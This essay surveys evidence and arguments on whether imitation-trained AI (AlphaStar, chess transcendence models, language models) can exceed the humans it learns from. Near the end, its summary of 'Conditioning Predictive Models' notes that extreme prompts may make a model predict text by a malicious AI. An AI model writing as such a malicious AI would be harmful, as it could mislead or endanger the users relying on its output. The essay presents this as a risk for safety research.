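In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's bases in real time. A player sees only part of the map and has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained a program called AlphaStar to play the game. They entered it anonymously on the game's official online ladder before and after reinforcement learning.

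AlphaStar first learned only by imitating human players. It trained on 971,000 recorded games by players rated above 3,500, the top 22 percent, and then on 16,000 wins by players rated above 6,200. These ratings work much like Elo ratings. On the ladder, this version averaged 3,699, higher than 84 percent of players but near the bottom of the group it had copied.

That is lower than the slowdown view predicts, since a perfect imitator would play about as well as the players it copied. A likely reason is that a game takes thousands of actions, so small errors of imitation add up and lead to situations that are rare in the recorded games. In both StarCraft and Go, pure imitation fell short of expert level, so neither result tests whether it would stall there.

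AlphaStar then spent 44 days in reinforcement learning. Plain self-play works less well in StarCraft than in Go, because one strategy may beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first, and a program that always adapts to its latest opponent can keep cycling through the same strategies. Vinyals and colleagues therefore set up a league in which the main programs played against themselves and their predecessors, while other programs specialised in finding their weaknesses. After 27 days AlphaStar was in the top 0.5 percent of players. By the end it had ratings of 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835 with the game's three armies, above 99.8 percent of ranked players.

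Switching from imitation to learning from results added about 2,350 points to what AlphaStar had achieved, which is the kind of gain the slowdown view predicts. However, AlphaStar did not become superhuman. About 90,000 people were ranked on the server, so up to 180 of them may have been better. DeepMind also limited the program's speed to keep the contest fair. AlphaStar therefore provides no evidence about how fast progress is above human level.

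The most informative part of the AlphaStar work is a set of smaller experiments on one map and with one army, in which the team varied how much the program used human games:

| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies as well | 1,540 |

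On this scale, a program that never does anything scores 0, and the game's built-in "very easy" opponent scores 418. Reinforcement learning without human games produced a player much worse than the weakest serious opponent in the game, whereas in Go it had surpassed the human-trained program in a day.

Vinyals and colleagues explain the difference with an example. Suppose a program has learned to fight with ground troops. To discover that aircraft are better, it would have to collect the right resources, put up the right buildings in the right order, produce the aircraft and fly them well. This takes thousands of steps, and a program that does only some of them, or does them badly, will lose more often than before, so it learns to avoid aircraft. From human games, the program can learn a complete strategy that works and then improve on it.

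AlphaStar also had to learn from whether it won or lost, without the search that AlphaGo Zero used to improve. A Go program can work out exactly what the board will look like after any sequence of moves, so it can search for a better move and learn from it. A StarCraft player doesn't know what the opponent is doing out of sight, which makes looking ahead much harder.

The middle rows of the table show, surprisingly, that imitation followed by reinforcement learning was only 84 points better than imitation alone. The large gains came when the program kept referring to human play throughout its training. Human data gave the program a starting point and also kept it from forgetting strategies it had not yet learned to use well. These were short runs on a simplified version of the game, so they show that learning without human data would have taken a great deal of training, but not whether it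 was possible.

### Beyond games

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that AlphaGo Zero had "blasted through the human level". He explained that reinforcement learning can teach skills beyond those people have if there is an objective way to rate very good performance, as there is in Go.

Go programs can also practice very quickly and easily. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, or about 19 a second. A person who played five games a day for 50 years would play about 91,000, less than a fiftieth as many. A system learning medicine this way would need millions of patients and might have to wait years to find out whether a treatment had worked. Ord also pointed out that these programs were narrow. AlphaZero could learn three board games but could not play games that involve chance or hidden cards.

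These limits are a reason to use human data, but imitation learning needs examples to imitate. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that if nobody had ever played Go, imitation learning would be a hopeless way to build a Go program, while AlphaZero would work just as well as it does now. He makes the same argument about language and science. Our ancestors developed both without a teacher, so some way of learning must be able to produce them without examples.

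*You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026) extends the argument to learning itself. A network can easily learn to copy AlphaZero's moves at one stage of its training. But Byrnes thinks that a network shown AlphaZero's whole progression from random play to grandmaster level could not continue that progression without further training of its own. AlphaZero improves because its network changes over millions of training steps, and a network that no longer changes has no practical way to reproduce the effect of those steps. Byrnes expects the same failure from a model that imitates scientists, because people also change as they learn.

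One critic in the comments under the post argued that a language model can write notes to itself and build on them later, so it could keep learning even though its network stays fixed. Byrnes answered that notes help only a reader who can understand them. He proposed training a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then giving it linear algebra textbooks and seeing whether it could make progress on hard questions the books don't answer. He predicts that it could not, but nobody has run the experiment. If he is right, a model that copied people who make discoveries would not learn to keep making them itself, and the slowdown view would be correct about models that only imitate.

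Even then, human data may be the more efficient way to begin. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, the AI researcher Jason Wei says of his own field that imitation is useful until a model succeeds at least some of the time. After that, it does better to learn from its own attempts, since its strengths differ from those of people. The value of starting with human data depends on the task. In Go, it gave the human-trained network a lead of less than a day, but in StarCraft, the program trained without it never caught up with the game's easiest opponent.

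## Chess models trained only on human games

The Go and StarCraft programs did not settle whether pure imitation can produce a program better than the players it imitates. A more direct test is to train a program only on weak players' games. If it then beats all of those players, their skill is not a strict limit on its own.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) use "transcendence" to mean that a model trained only to imitate outperforms every source of its data. In *Transcendence*, they worked out mathematically when this can happen, and then trained chess models on games by players below a chosen rating.

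### An exact copy scores only the average

Suppose that *k* players supply the training games. In a position *x*, player *i* chooses move *y* with probability *f*ᵢ(*y*|*x*). Each move has a reward *r*(*x*, *y*), for example the chance of winning after it. A player's overall score *R* is the average reward of that player's moves over all the test positions:

*R*(*f*) = average over *x* of Σ *f*(*y*|*x*) *r*(*x*, *y*), summing over the moves *y*.

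A trained model *f̂* achieves transcendence if it scores higher than the best single player:

*R*(*f̂*) > maxᵢ *R*(*f*ᵢ).

Training on everybody's moves pushes the model towards the mixture of all the players, just as it pushed the model in the earlier arithmetic example towards the seven-to-three split. A model that has learned the mixture perfectly plays as if it drew one of the *k* players at random before every move and let that player choose. Its score is therefore

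*R*(*f̂*) = (1/*k*) Σ *R*(*f*ᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ *R*(*f*ᵢ),

because an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. Three players who score 40, 50 and 60 produce a model that scores 50. This is Proposition 1 of Zhang and colleagues, and it holds even with unlimited data and a network of any size.

The proof assumes that each player is equally likely to supply the example in every position. Suppose Anna finds the best move in 80 percent of openings but only 40 percent of endgames, while Boris does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 60 percent. If each supplies half of the examples of each kind, a model that copies the examples exactly also scores 60 percent. But if Anna supplies three-quarters of the openings and Boris three-quarters of the endgames, the model scores 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 40 = 70 percent on both kinds and outscores both players overall. Zhang and colleagues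 mention this possibility but leave it to later work.

### Choosing the likeliest move

If the assumption holds, the only way past the average is to change, after training, how the model picks its moves. The model gives every move a probability, and a setting called the temperature (*τ*) adjusts those probabilities before a move is picked. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, and lower temperatures exaggerate the differences between them. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/*τ* and rescales the results to add up to one. If three moves have probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to 65.8, 23.7 and 10.5 percent, and a temperature of 0.1 gives the first move more than 99 percent.

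If a model has learned the mixture of players perfectly, the probability it gives a move is the share of the players' choices that went to that move. Always playing the most likely move therefore amounts to taking a majority vote among the players on every move.

Whether voting helps depends on the kinds of mistakes the voters make. If a position has two plausible moves and each of three players independently finds the better one 60 percent of the time, all three find it 0.6³ = 21.6 percent of the time, and exactly two find it 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2 percent of the time. The majority is therefore right 64.8 percent of the time, more often than any one player. With 101 such players, it would be right about 98 percent of the time.

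Now suppose the position contains a trap. A pawn looks free, and 60 percent of players take it and lose a piece. Their mistakes are no longer independent, because they all fall for the same trap. The majority choice is to take the pawn, however many players vote. A model that copied the players at a temperature of 1 would avoid the trap 40 percent of the time. Lowering the temperature makes the model take the pawn more often, so it plays this position worse.

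Zhang and colleagues prove that a low enough temperature produces transcendence if and only if always playing the most popular move scores higher than the best player does. They also show that training on a single player can be enough. For example, a player might choose at random among 20 legal moves half the time and play the best one otherwise. That player makes the best move 52.5 percent of the time and each of the others 2.5 percent of the time, so a model that always picks the most common move plays perfectly. Even if the player chose at random 95 percent of the time, the best move would still be the most common, and a model with enough data would still play perfectly. In practice, no model learns grandmaster chess from such a weak player, because real players' mistakes are far from random. How much a model can improve on real players depends on how random their mistakes are.

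### Players below 1000, 1300 and 1500

Zhang and colleagues started with about a billion games played on the chess website Lichess between January and October 2023. They trained three networks on these games, leaving out players rated above 1000 for the first, 1300 for the second and 1500 for the third. Each network was a transformer, the type used in modern language models, with 50 million parameters (adjustable numbers).

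The models read the games as plain text, one character at a time, in the form "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". They were not given a board, the rules or player ratings. If a model failed to produce a legal move in five attempts, it lost the game.

To rate the models, the team had each one play 100 games against each of three strength levels of Stockfish. They had already estimated those levels at 1552, 1842 and 2142 on Lichess's scale by playing them against programs that imitate people of known ratings. At a temperature of 0.001, where a model nearly always plays its favourite move, the results were:

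| Highest rating in the training games | Model's rating | Gain over the best source |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | about 1500 | about 500 |
| 1300 | about 1500 | about 200 |
| 1500 | no higher than its data | none |

With a lead of 500 points, the first model would be expected to score about 95 percent against the strongest players it had learned from. None of the models surpassed its sources at a temperature of 1, as Proposition 1 predicts. The ratings are rough, since the Stockfish levels are uncertain by about 50 points and the team elsewhere puts the first model nearer 1450. But errors of that size could not produce a gain of 500 points.

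The team also used 100 of the first model's games to examine where its gain came from. Stockfish estimated the model's chance of winning after each possible move. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised this chance by only about two percentage points on average, from 37.8 to 40.0 percent. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6 to 29.6 percent. Most of the benefit came from a few positions where the improvement was large.

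In one of them, Black's queen could capture a bishop or a rook, but White would then take the queen. At a high temperature the model sometimes made these captures, and at a low temperature it made a safe one instead. Many weak players might take the rook, but more would play a sensible move, so a vote among weak players can produce stronger play than they manage individually. A beginner may play 35 reasonable moves and then lose with one blunder, but most other beginners would not have blundered at that moment.

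### Why did the gain disappear?

Zhang and colleagues prefer the explanation that better players are less diverse. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 who makes random errors, but that a 1500 does not resemble a 2000 who makes random errors. The difference between a 1500 and a 2000 would then be knowledge that almost no 1500 has, and a vote cannot supply knowledge that most voters lack.

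If that is right, a model surpasses the players it imitates by less when they are stronger, because they make fewer scattered errors for a vote to remove. A model of the best players in the world would gain the least, as the slowdown view predicts for the top of the human range.

The team checked this by measuring how much players disagree. For positions that came up more than 100 times in a sample of a million games, they calculated the entropy of the players' moves, which is high when choices are spread out and low when most players choose the same move. Average entropy fell from the 1000 collection to the 1300 collection and again to the 1500 collection.

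This is consistent with the explanation but is only a weak test of it. Almost every middlegame position is unique, so the measurement mainly covers openings and endgames, but many decisive blunders happen in the middlegame. Entropy is also zero whether all players choose the best move or all make the same mistake, so it doesn't show whether the move they agree on is good. A better test would measure how often the most popular move is a mistake and whether that share grows with rating.

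A simpler explanation is that a network of this size, which sees only a text record of the moves and loses if it repeatedly suggests an illegal one, may reach a rating of about 1500 on any reasonable supply of games. The gain would then shrink as the sources improve only because the sources get closer to that fixed limit. Two of the models reached about 1500 even though their sources were 300 points apart, and the third did not get beyond 1500 either.

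### Stronger teachers, better networks

Later work makes it possible to compare these explanations. Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, put the model trained on players up to 1500 on one scale with a range of newer ones, including several of Badanin's own. Each played about 1,000 games against Stockfish set to a strength of 2000, always choosing its likeliest legal move and never looking ahead:

| What the model learned from | Parameters | Rating |
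|---|---|---|
| Players rated up to 1500 (the model of Zhang and colleagues) | 51 million | 1733 |
| Games in which both players were rated 1800 or more | 210 million | 1837 |
| The same, then games with a player rated 2200 or more | 166 million | 1890 |
| The same again, then Magnus Carlsen's online games | 166 million | 1903 |
| Human games at all levels (Maia-3) | 79 million | 2271 |
| Stockfish's evaluations of moves (three networks) | 9 to 270 million | 2403 to 2584 |

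In the first four rows, the models appear to be approaching a ceiling. Each source is hundreds of points stronger than the last, up to the best player in the world, but the models improve by 104, then 53, then 13 points, and the last gain is within the margin of error.

These models may even play worse than the people they copied. The ratings are on Stockfish's own scale, which does not match Lichess ratings and seems to run high. A model that Zhang and colleagues could not get above 1500 scores 1733 on it, partly because Badanin allowed only legal moves. If the scale also runs high for stronger models, one trained on games by players rated above 2200 plays several hundred points below them.

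However, ratings from games against a single opponent can be misleading. When Badanin's three models played the model in the table's first row, they scored 86.5, 90.0 and 93.9 percent. Those scores correspond to leads of about 320, 380 and 475 rating points, much more than the 104, 157 and 170 in the table. On this evidence, better teachers made a considerable difference.

The Carlsen model is also a poor test of what an imitator could learn from Carlsen. Badanin trained 14 such models, each on one top player's games, and concluded that they mostly failed because there were too few games. The largest collection has about two million positions, compared with 78 billion in the first stage of training. The model that moved furthest towards its player, Hikaru Nakamura, lost 40 points. The voting explanation would predict this loss, since a model of one person can't cancel out errors across many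 players, but a shortage of data could also cause it.

The fifth row is harder to reconcile with a ceiling near 1900. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained Maia-3 on human blitz games to predict players' moves. It has fewer than half as many parameters as Badanin's first model, yet its rating is more than 400 points higher. Monroe and colleagues designed the network specifically for chess. It receives the board as 64 squares, along with the previous seven positions, and can adjust to how different pieces move. It also receives the players' ratings, so Badanin could have it predict the moves of a player rated 2800, whereas the model in the first row had to average over everyone in its data.

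So the design of the network can matter more than a gap of several hundred rating points between the teachers. A model that stops improving near its teachers' level may not have learned everything their games contain.

Strong players also calculate, which these models do not do. A grandmaster may spend a minute working out what follows a sacrifice, but the game record contains only the move. A model that plays without search has to reproduce the result of that calculation in a single pass through the network. Zhang (a different Zhang), Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, tested how much this matters with Allie, a program that learned from 91 million human games to predict moves, thinking times and results. Several versions of Allie played 7,483 games against people on Lichess.

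Without search, Allie did worse as its opponents got better and fell short of those rated 2000 and above, even when it always played its most likely move. With a search of about 50 continuations per move on average, and more in positions where people would think for longer, it matched players rated 2500. Allie still learned only from human games, but the search evaluated positions using Allie's estimate of who would win, which it had learned from the results of those games, so its play was no longer purely imitation. It also does not count as transcendence, because Allie matched strong players but did not surpass the best of them.

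Game records leave out the players' calculation, which could produce the same pattern as a lack of diversity. Weak players calculate little, so a network can learn most of what goes into their moves and average out their blunders. The stronger the players, the more their moves depend on the missing calculation.

The lack of calculation cannot be the whole explanation, because the networks in the last row of the table don't calculate either. The smallest has 9 million parameters and outplays every model in Badanin's comparison that was trained on human games and plays without search, including one with 5.6 billion. So a small network can play much better chess without calculating than networks have so far learned to play from human games. The engine-taught networks had a stronger and more informative teacher, because Stockfish rates every legal move in a position, while a human game shows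 only the move chosen and not whether it was good. Without such ratings, a model needs a very large number of games to learn which human moves are mistakes. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues found that doubling the size of their network hardly improved its predictions, and concluded that the number of human games on the internet was the main limit.

Badanin's comparison also includes Matilda, a program that uses Stockfish to choose among the moves Maia-3 predicts are likely. Matilda is rated about 3000, some 700 points above Maia-3 alone. Evidently the moves people would consider include very strong ones, but imitating people isn't enough to identify them.

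None of these projects varied only the strength of the players, so their results can't show how quickly a model's advantage over the players it learned from shrinks as those players get stronger. Measuring that would require training the same network on equal numbers of games from successive rating bands, up to master level, and rating each model on the same scale as the players in its training data.

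### Three ways to outperform the experts

A chess vote combines the choices of people attempting the same task. People who know different subjects can add to one another's knowledge in other ways, as Anna and Boris did with openings and endgames. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways in which an imitator can outperform its sources. In skill denoising, the experts' independent errors cancel out, as in the chess experiment. In skill selection, the model answers each question as the people who know that subject would. In skill generalisation, it combines facts from different experts to answer a question none of them could answer alone.

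To test all three, they made up facts about invented people and places, so that no model could know the answers in advance. They created simulated experts, gave each some true and some false beliefs, and had them write sentences such as "The capital of A is B". They then trained a small language model, GPT-2, on the sentences and asked it to complete the facts.

With 100 experts who each knew only 20 percent of the facts, denoising raised the model's accuracy to more than 80 percent at a temperature of zero. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20 percent. The true answer can win with only a fifth of the votes because the false answers are spread over many names.

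That depends on errors being independent, which Abreu and colleagues arranged by design. They point out that people who don't know a subject often share the same misconceptions about it. Skill selection can overcome this if people write mostly about what they know. For two experts *a* and *b*, they prove that an exact copy can beat both only if

average over *x* of [*r*ₓ(*a*) − *r*ₓ(*b*)] × [*g*(*a*|*x*) − *g*(*b*|*x*)] > 0.

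The first bracket is how much better expert *a* does on question *x*, and the second is how much more of the training data on that question comes from *a*. For Anna and Boris, the product is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 in both openings and endgames, so the condition holds. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If Anna were better at both and supplied most of the examples of both, the average would be positive, but mixing in Boris's moves would still make the copy worse than Anna.

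In the experiment, each expert knew 1 or 10 percent of the facts, concentrated in certain subjects. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect. Accuracy rose as the experts kept more strictly to their own subjects.

Generalisation was much harder. If one expert knows which country a composer was born in and another knows that country's currency, neither alone can name the currency of the composer's birthplace. Abreu and colleagues gave a larger, billion-parameter model 80,000 examples of two-step questions that a single expert could answer, then tested it on questions that needed two experts. It got 34 percent right, compared with 20 percent for a shortcut that ignores the intermediate step, even though it had learned nearly all of the individual facts. Rephrasing the training sentences in more varied ways raised the score to 37 percent.

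Letting the model write down the intermediate step raised its accuracy to more than 60 percent. Once it has written the country's name, it only has to give that country's currency, which one of the experts knew. Writing out the steps turns one generalisation problem into two selection problems, which the model was already good at.

The evidence from real language is weaker. Zhang and colleagues gave several language models a reading test on Wikipedia articles and found that lower temperatures improved their scores. This shows that choosing the most likely answer works better than sampling. But the researchers didn't compare the models with the people whose writing the models learned from, so the result doesn't show transcendence.

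Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not cover what they call skill discovery. Their experiments could not have shown it, because the answer to every question was already in the experts' facts or followed from two of them. The same limit applies to a vote among chess players, which can correct a blunder only if enough voters would have played something better. Zhang and colleagues say their results offer no evidence that a model could find solutions beyond the ability of human experts.

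## Does predicting human text stop at human ability?

Language models learn the same way as the chess models, but their text contains much more than people's attempts at one task. It includes experimental results, weather records and accounts of what happened to patients, and the people who wrote these down often could not have predicted them. AI safety researchers disagree about whether a model that predicts such text well enough could become more capable than its writers. They have argued mostly in online essays and comments, using thought experiments more than measurements. Nearly all of the argument is about models that only predict text, before any reinforcement learning.

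### The emulation argument

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who works on the long-term effects of AI, argued for a slowdown in a December 2023 essay. He argues that the non-event view doesn't apply to skills a model gets by emulating people. A language model can give decent legal advice because lawyers have written a lot of it. As the model gets closer to the best lawyers, it has less left to copy, so its progress should slow near peak human performance. He therefore thinks it is a mistake in principle to extend the trend in OpenAI's language models from GPT-2 to GPT-4 into the far superhuman range.

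Cotton-Barratt puts the slowdown near the level of the best writers because a prompt can narrow down who is likely to be writing. A model that copies everyone exactly is only average by default, since its predictions average over many possible authors. But when the prompt is the opening of an article in a specialist journal, the model gives most of the weight to specialists.

Cotton-Barratt's argument depends on distinguishing actual language models from two things they approximate. The first is the true distribution of human writing, meaning the probability of every continuation of every text, in our world and in others much like it, including some slightly in the future. The second is the best model anyone could learn from the text that exists, using an ideal learning method but a network of realistic size and limited computing (for example, all the world's computers for a year). This model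 would match the true distribution imperfectly, and actual models match it less well still, because they learn from less text and predict that text less accurately. He compares them to a drunk version of the best learnable model.

The true distribution and the best learnable model would differ on a text that asks for the remainder when a 352-digit number is divided by a 219-digit one. In the true distribution, the right answer would usually follow, because people who write down such answers have normally used a computer. The best learnable model would almost always get it wrong, because it produces each token with a single pass through its network, which is enough to recall facts and apply shortcuts but not to do a long calculation.

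Cotton-Barratt thinks the true distribution probably contains a great deal of knowledge about the world, perhaps more than people have. For example, it would show which new scientific theories were plausible continuations of present research. Even the true distribution has limits, because a text about a radically new technology is more likely to be fiction or a mistake than a report from a more advanced world. But the slowdown he describes applies to the models that people can actually train, which have to learn from existing text.

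*When Is Next-Token Prediction Useful?* (2026) points out that training shows a model only the continuation somebody happened to write, not how likely the alternatives were. If ten people answer the same sum, their answers give a fair idea of the probabilities, but most long sentences occur only once. Text also leaves out facts and intentions that writers rely on.

Cotton-Barratt makes an exception for abilities that belong to the training process, such as learning a language or, probably, generalising from patterns. A model doesn't acquire these by copying people who were good at them, so he sees no reason for progress on them to slow down at human level.

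Next-token prediction is the clearest case of models surpassing people, and it happened early. *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* reports that people did consistently worse than even a 12-layer network of about the size and quality of OpenAI's GPT-1. That network was still far below human level at answering questions. It could be better at one and worse at the other because training weights every token equally, while people care about only a few. In "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of Kenya", a reader cares whether the model can predict "Kenya", but predicting "capital" after "the" counts just as much in training.

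### Why prediction can be harder than writing

A cruder form of the emulation argument is that a model cannot become more intelligent than the people whose text it learns from. Yudkowsky (2023) replied in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a text can require more intelligence than writing it.

He imagines a list on the internet in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the two primes. One line might be "221, 13, 17". Its author picked 13 and 17 and multiplied them. A model reads from left to right, so it sees 221 and has to work out 13, which takes six attempts if it tries the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13). For 8,633 it would have to try 24 primes before finding that the answer is 89 × 97, though the author again did only one multiplication. When the primes have hundreds of digits, a computer can multiply them in an instant, but no known method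 would let today's computers recover them in a reasonable time.

Training rewards a model that can do this. Suppose the author chose two different primes at random for each line from the 25 below 100, and always wrote the smaller one first. There are 300 such pairs. A model that had learned how the pairs were chosen but didn't use the product would give each pair a probability of 1/300, and its penalty for every line would be ln 300, or about 5.7. A model that could factor the product would give the right pair a probability of nearly one, and its penalty would be close to zero.

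Matching the distribution of texts exactly can require abilities that none of the writers had. The model has to predict how a text continues from the words already on the page, while the writer knew something that wasn't on the page yet. If the list had put the primes first ("13, 17, 221"), predicting it would have needed nothing harder than multiplication. This is consistent with the earlier result that training never rewards a model for being better than its source, because the model is still only matching how texts continue.

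Yudkowsky gives several other reasons why prediction is hard. People spend hours or days on some texts, but a model has to predict each word in a fixed number of steps. People also make mistakes, which a good predictor has to anticipate. For example, a pupil who forgets to carry the one might write that 47 plus 38 is 75. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who guesses which errors her character would make and can perform them without being prone to them herself.

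He concluded that the task GPTs are trained on is harder than being a human. He did not claim that GPT-4 could do everything the task rewards, and he thought a GPT would obviously fail on large primes.

### Who decides the next word

A reader of Cotton-Barratt's essay objected that his argument holds only for text whose content comes from people. If someone trained the same kind of network on weather station readings, its accuracy would not depend on how well people can predict them. The same is true of DNA sequences and web server logs, which both appear in ordinary training text.

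*Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* extends the point to text that people typed. Everything the writers came into contact with helped cause that text, so it may be better to think of the whole universe as its author. For example, if someone posts games between two copies of Stockfish, a chess engine that plays better than any human, a model would predict the games better if it could play as well as Stockfish. One reader added the example of results sections in scientific papers, since people would not have needed to run the experiments if they could have predicted the results.

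A model that copied Stockfish's games could become superhuman without surpassing its source, because Stockfish is already superhuman. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives a better example of how prediction could take a model beyond its source, which it credits to Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares. Doctors encounter a new disease they don't understand and record that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later developed a fever. A weak model would guess "fever" because the word often appears near "cough", but to predict the fever reliably, a model would need some theory of the disease, which the doctors did not have. AGI Friday expects the theory to emerge as predictions become more accurate but gives no evidence of a model that discovered one in this way.

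Even if a model did form the theory, it might not give better medical advice as a result. The doctor decides which diagnosis goes in the notes, and training rewards the model for predicting that diagnosis, right or wrong. A model could therefore become much better than any doctor at predicting fevers, which depend on the patient's body, and still write the diagnosis an ordinary doctor would have written. To benefit from what the model had learned, someone would have to ask it a different question, such as how similar patients did after each treatment.

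So the emulation argument is strongest where the quality of the output depends on the writer's own thinking, as in legal advice, strategy or proofs, and weak where the writer only reported what happened.

### Does a harder task produce a more capable model?

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, posted the main criticism under Yudkowsky's essay. He agreed that text prediction has no ceiling at human level but thought the essay's reasoning did not support its conclusions, because the difficulty of a task is a poor guide to what a system will learn from it. People would profit from predicting lottery numbers, and some try, but nobody learns to do it. Someone in the same discussion gave another example: offering a person a million dollars to settle P versus NP, a famous open problem in computer science, within five minutes does not make that person smarter.

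Kulveit also pointed out that the human brain has a prediction task without a ceiling. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes the underlying theory, that the brain learns by predicting what it will sense next and adjusting itself when it is wrong. To predict everything they sense, people would have to understand more or less the whole universe, and they don't. Calling text prediction "harder than being a human" compares the full difficulty of that task with the level humans happen to reach at their own.

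Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, illustrated the problem with a version of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. In practice, a system trained on it would ignore the encrypted message and win a third of the time. It couldn't learn to break the code gradually, because breaking half of it wouldn't win any more games.

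What a model learns also depends on where its limited capacity reduces the loss most. Suppose that one passage in a million is a line from the list of primes. Learning to factor would lower the loss by 5.7 on each of those lines, or by an average of 0.0000057 per passage. A slightly better grasp of grammar that lowered the loss by only 0.0001 on every passage would reduce the average about 18 times as much. A network of limited size would learn the grammar first and might never learn to factor.

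Kulveit applied similar reasoning to human error. Often the easiest way to predict a systematic mistake is to go through the same faulty steps, so a network might learn to add as the pupil does, rather than gain the actress's detached understanding of how the pupil adds. Random mistakes are almost impossible to predict. Yudkowsky had imagined a mind that hears someone inventing nonsense words and gives the next one, "mongo", a 20 percent chance. Kulveit thought that a mind that could do this would be far beyond superintelligence, and that no realistic predictor would devote its resources to this.

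Yudkowsky answered that he had meant only that being a human isn't enough to solve GPT's task. He was arguing against the claim that a model has no use for abilities that the writers of its training text lacked. In later reviews of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one defender restated the point in terms of training, saying that when a model reaches human ability, the penalty for wrong predictions still pushes it to improve. This claim holds up against the criticism, but it is modest. The push might be weak, or it might favour improvements nobody cares about, and we can't infer from it how fast the model would improve.

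Christiano thought the more important issue was how a model uses human reasoning. A very capable model might think for itself *in order to* predict what a person would write, while a weaker one might think *by* predicting what a person would write, copying steps that lead to correct conclusions for the same reasons as when people take them. He suggested asking a model to predict how a news story will turn out, and then asking it to predict what a person would write while reasoning about the same story step by step. If the second method gives better forecasts, some of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning.

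In 2023 he thought each method was better in some respects, since models had absorbed facts about news stories that people don't know. But he thought copying human steps was more useful for applying models to most economically important work. He agreed that a perfect predictor would have almost no need for the copied steps, but he expected AI to transform the world long before any model came close to perfect prediction. If he was right, the models that matter for the slowdown view would still get much of their ability from copying human steps.

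### Asking for more than anyone wrote

Even if a model learns mostly from ordinary people, someone could ask it to write as an extraordinary one. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that a model that predicts people well must have learned how their thoughts and characteristics produce their behaviour. He argued that it should then be able to work out what someone with much greater insight and wisdom would do, even if no such person exists. He said this insight would come from the data of regular people, and thought the method would work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

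The argument requires the model to extrapolate from the differences between good and mediocre physicists' reasoning in its training data to reasoning better than the best physicist's. Sutskever himself later doubted how well models generalise. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he suggested that poor generalisation might help explain why models did so much better on tests than in real use.

In a small test, Badanin had the chess model Maia-3 predict the moves of a player rated 2800, and it fell far short of that strength. Specifying the rating did not enable the model to calculate moves ahead. Human players rated 2800 exist, so asking for a player better than any human would presumably have gone worse.

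Another way to prompt a model for better performance is to state a good outcome at the start. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay, a commenter called titotal imagined a future GPT trained on every human chess game but no engine games. He argued that it would focus on modelling Magnus Carlsen and would lose badly to the chess engine Stockfish. Tom Shlomi answered that texts often give the result before the events that led to it. If the training games named the winner first, a good enough predictor could reach superhuman strength when its side was named as the winner in the prompt.

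Some invented numbers show how this would work and where it would stop. Suppose that in some position players choose a sound move 70 percent of the time and then win 60 percent of their games, and otherwise make a blunder and win only 20 percent. Among the games they win, the share with the sound move is

(0.7 × 0.6) / (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.42 / 0.48 = 87.5 percent.

Announcing a win therefore raises the probability of the sound move from 70 to 87.5 percent. Over a whole game, improvements like this could add up to play that no human manages consistently. But the announcement can't raise the probability of a brilliant move that no human would ever consider, because that probability starts at zero. A player can also win because the opponent plays badly, so the model may predict a weak opponent instead of a strong winner. titotal accepted that a future GPT might beat the best human this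 way, but he thought it would still be matching patterns in human games, a restriction that Stockfish doesn't have.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when the request becomes more extreme. It treats a language model as a predictor of what a "camera" will record, where the camera is the whole process that turns events in the world into training text. The model treats a prompt as something the camera has recorded, infers what state of the world most likely produced it, and predicts what the camera would record next.

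A prompt can call for much more than one person's work. If it describes researchers starting a project and then gives the heading of their report a year later, a good enough model would have to predict a year of their work. Hubinger and colleagues put the upper end at anything a conceivable person or group could do. A group can do better work than any individual, so human-like output could still be superhuman on a particular task.

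Beyond that level, the model would predict what an AI would write rather than what a person would. Suppose it assumes that AI systems write one text in a thousand, and the prompt introduces a proof that would appear in one in a billion human texts and one in a thousand AI texts. The odds are then about 1,000 to 1 that the author is an AI. Hubinger and colleagues see this mainly as a danger, since the AI whose writing the model predicts might be malicious. They also rule out reaching the same level in small steps, by feeding each year's research back in as the starting point for the next, because a year of research that appears overnight is itself a sign that an AI produced it.

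The analysis by Hubinger and colleagues implies that a predictor is not limited to the best human output, but also that a prompt adds no ability. A model that cannot find a proof still will not find it when prompted to imitate a superintelligent author. They advise against asking a model for more than it can do, because doing so increases the danger without improving the result.

### The imitation plateau

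Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who studies the theory of AI alignment, suggested that if the emulation argument is right, imitating a person may be much easier than learning to act well in the world directly. A learning method can fail when what it models is too complex for it to represent, as the world always is, but a human mind may be simple enough. So a method could imitate human thinking well while lacking something that people use to learn for themselves.

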